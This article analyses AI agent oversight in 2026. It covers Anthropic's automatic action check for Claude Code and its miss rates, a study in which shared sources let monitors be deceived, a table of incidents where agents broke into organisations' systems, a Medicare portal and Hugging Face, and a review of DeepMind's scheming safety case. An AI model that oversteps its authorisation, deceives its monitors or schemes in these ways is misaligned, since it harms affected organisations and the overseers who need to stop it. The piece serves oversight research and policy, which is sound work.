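Since 14 August 2026, an automatic check has replaced most of these requests by default for Claude Code users on individual and small-team plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A second AI model checks each risky action before it happens. It receives the user's instructions and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must hand over to a person, and if nobody is there, the program ends.

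Anthropic tested this check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 89% of them.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table also shows how much testers would add as a second safeguard. They refused six of the 116 commands that got past the automatic check, or 5%, less than half their overall refusal rate. Requiring both the automatic check and a tester's approval would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People and software apparently found the same commands hard to recognise, as physicists do with certain errors in radiotherapy plans.

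All these results come from the developer, Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. It reports that business customers who adopted the automatic check produce about 25% more finished code changes. The commands in the experiment were also "clearly dangerous", which favours any check that looks for known dangers.

An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a harder test on 52 real actions in which the company's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up. The check missed 17% of them, though with only 52 cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Staff had refused these actions or flagged them later, so the collection leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as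 one the user had agreed to.

The check works in two stages. The quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions, but it also flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, which cut false stops to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the full check would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Five false stops for each correct one is tolerable here because the agent usually just tries something else.

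Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weak evidence on its own, because an AI model graded the sessions and people who choose to approve by hand may do riskier work. In the earlier account, Anthropic wrote that the automatic check is arguably a step back for anyone who reads every request carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

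Adding more automatic checks may not help much if they all read the same information. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to deceive the monitors went through a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

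Their own study examined what could have caught the errors in 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next step but kept its false belief. An independent AI judge could have reached 74% of the failures, and human review 33%.

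These percentages don't measure how often warnings work, because the sample contains only failures and leaves out every run in which a warning prevented one. The figure for human review is a guess about what a reviewer would have seen, since no people took part in the runs. An AI model made all these judgements, including the one that AI judges would be more useful than people, and nobody has yet checked a sample by hand.

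### How long the 2026 incidents lasted

Several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show how long an agent's errors can go on before anybody steps in.

| What happened | Began | Came to light | What the company stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during wrongly configured tests | April | Disclosed on 30 July | Outside hacking tests and some training, for several weeks |
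| OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal | June | Discovered in August, government told in September | Work with its most capable models, in September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test | 11 July | Disclosed by Hugging Face on 16 July, traced by OpenAI on 20 July | The agents, and later some training |
| An OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | Reported by 25 September | That training run, then other work with its most capable models |

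In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out. By then the attack had been over for a week, so containing the agents could only prevent further harm. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Looking through them at ten seconds each would take one person over eight days without sleep.

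In the Medicare portal case, one to three months passed before the access was discovered, and the government learned of it only in the month after discovery. People who run a system that an agent has entered cannot check for damage or fix the security gap until someone tells them. A company's plan therefore needs a deadline for telling outsiders as well as a rule for stopping the agent.

These cases provide little evidence of how quickly developers usually notice trouble, because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered and most of those that a safeguard stopped at once. Anthropic describes one that a safeguard did stop. An agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The automatic check flagged the commands within seconds, before they ran, but only because somebody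 could define mass deletion as a danger in advance.

### When a developer stops itself

Pausing a training run harms nobody, so a safe state is easier to design for AI training than for a car or an airliner. The cost of pausing is commercial, and it grows if competitors continue.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the agent that had reached a chatbot, and the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government sites during the summer. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised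 to do.

The companies gave something up by pausing, which is evidence that such companies do sometimes slow down. But the pauses followed incidents, and a good stop rule should take effect before one. The restart condition is also loose. OpenAI said that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which, as stated, leaves the decision to the company that wants to restart. By contrast, a British train driver whose train has braked automatically at a red signal must speak to a signaller before moving again.

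In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version in force since 24 February 2026 drops that promise. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

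Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and others do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose influence over how the technology develops. That may well be true, and a pledge that a company would break under pressure does little good. Transformer nevertheless called the change "the end of voluntary pauses" in its headline. This objection is serious because no company has a significant lead in a close race, so the condition for pausing is never met, although that is when haste makes mistakes most likely. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is.

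Anthropic paused some of its work in August, though it had not pledged to. A company can therefore choose to stop without a written rule, at least after an embarrassing incident. A written rule is most useful before an incident, when the evidence is unclear and stopping is hard to justify to colleagues.

### A safety case that relied on human oversight

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Railways and other hazardous industries have used them for decades. A safety case can turn a vague condition such as "confident" into claims that outsiders can test, if they can see the evidence.

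Google DeepMind had already published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to do that, and tests suggest that Gemini lacks at least one of these. Six reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

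The reviewers praise the case as unusually explicit, but they found a weakness in its assumptions about supervisors. Its argument that severe harm would require exceptional stealth depends on the claim that people under the company's ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. The reviewers found no case studies, worked examples or data to support this claim, only a short argument that such oversight has worked with human employees so far. The case also covers use inside the company without specifying which teams would use the model, for what, or how anyone would oversee them.

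As counterexamples, the reviewers cite Knight Capital's trading losses and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. In both cases, a single change went through ordinary controls and did enormous damage, though nobody was hiding anything. Knight is a slightly weaker example because its $460 million loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which CrowdStrike easily exceeds. Both examples would still be relevant if Google DeepMind replied that its case concerns deliberate sabotage rather than accidents, because a model bent on sabotage could submit the same kind of faulty change and would not need much stealth if the person checking it approved it without scrutiny.

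The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the missing material may exist inside the company. They could not establish whether the safety case played any part in the decision to release the model. If it did, Google DeepMind could test the claim about ordinary oversight by planting harmful changes among those its staff review and counting how many they stop.

The reviewers also want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because developers are constantly working to improve several of the abilities that, according to this safety case, the model lacks. Such a statement would work as a stop rule if it also named the person who must halt the model's use when the behaviour appears.
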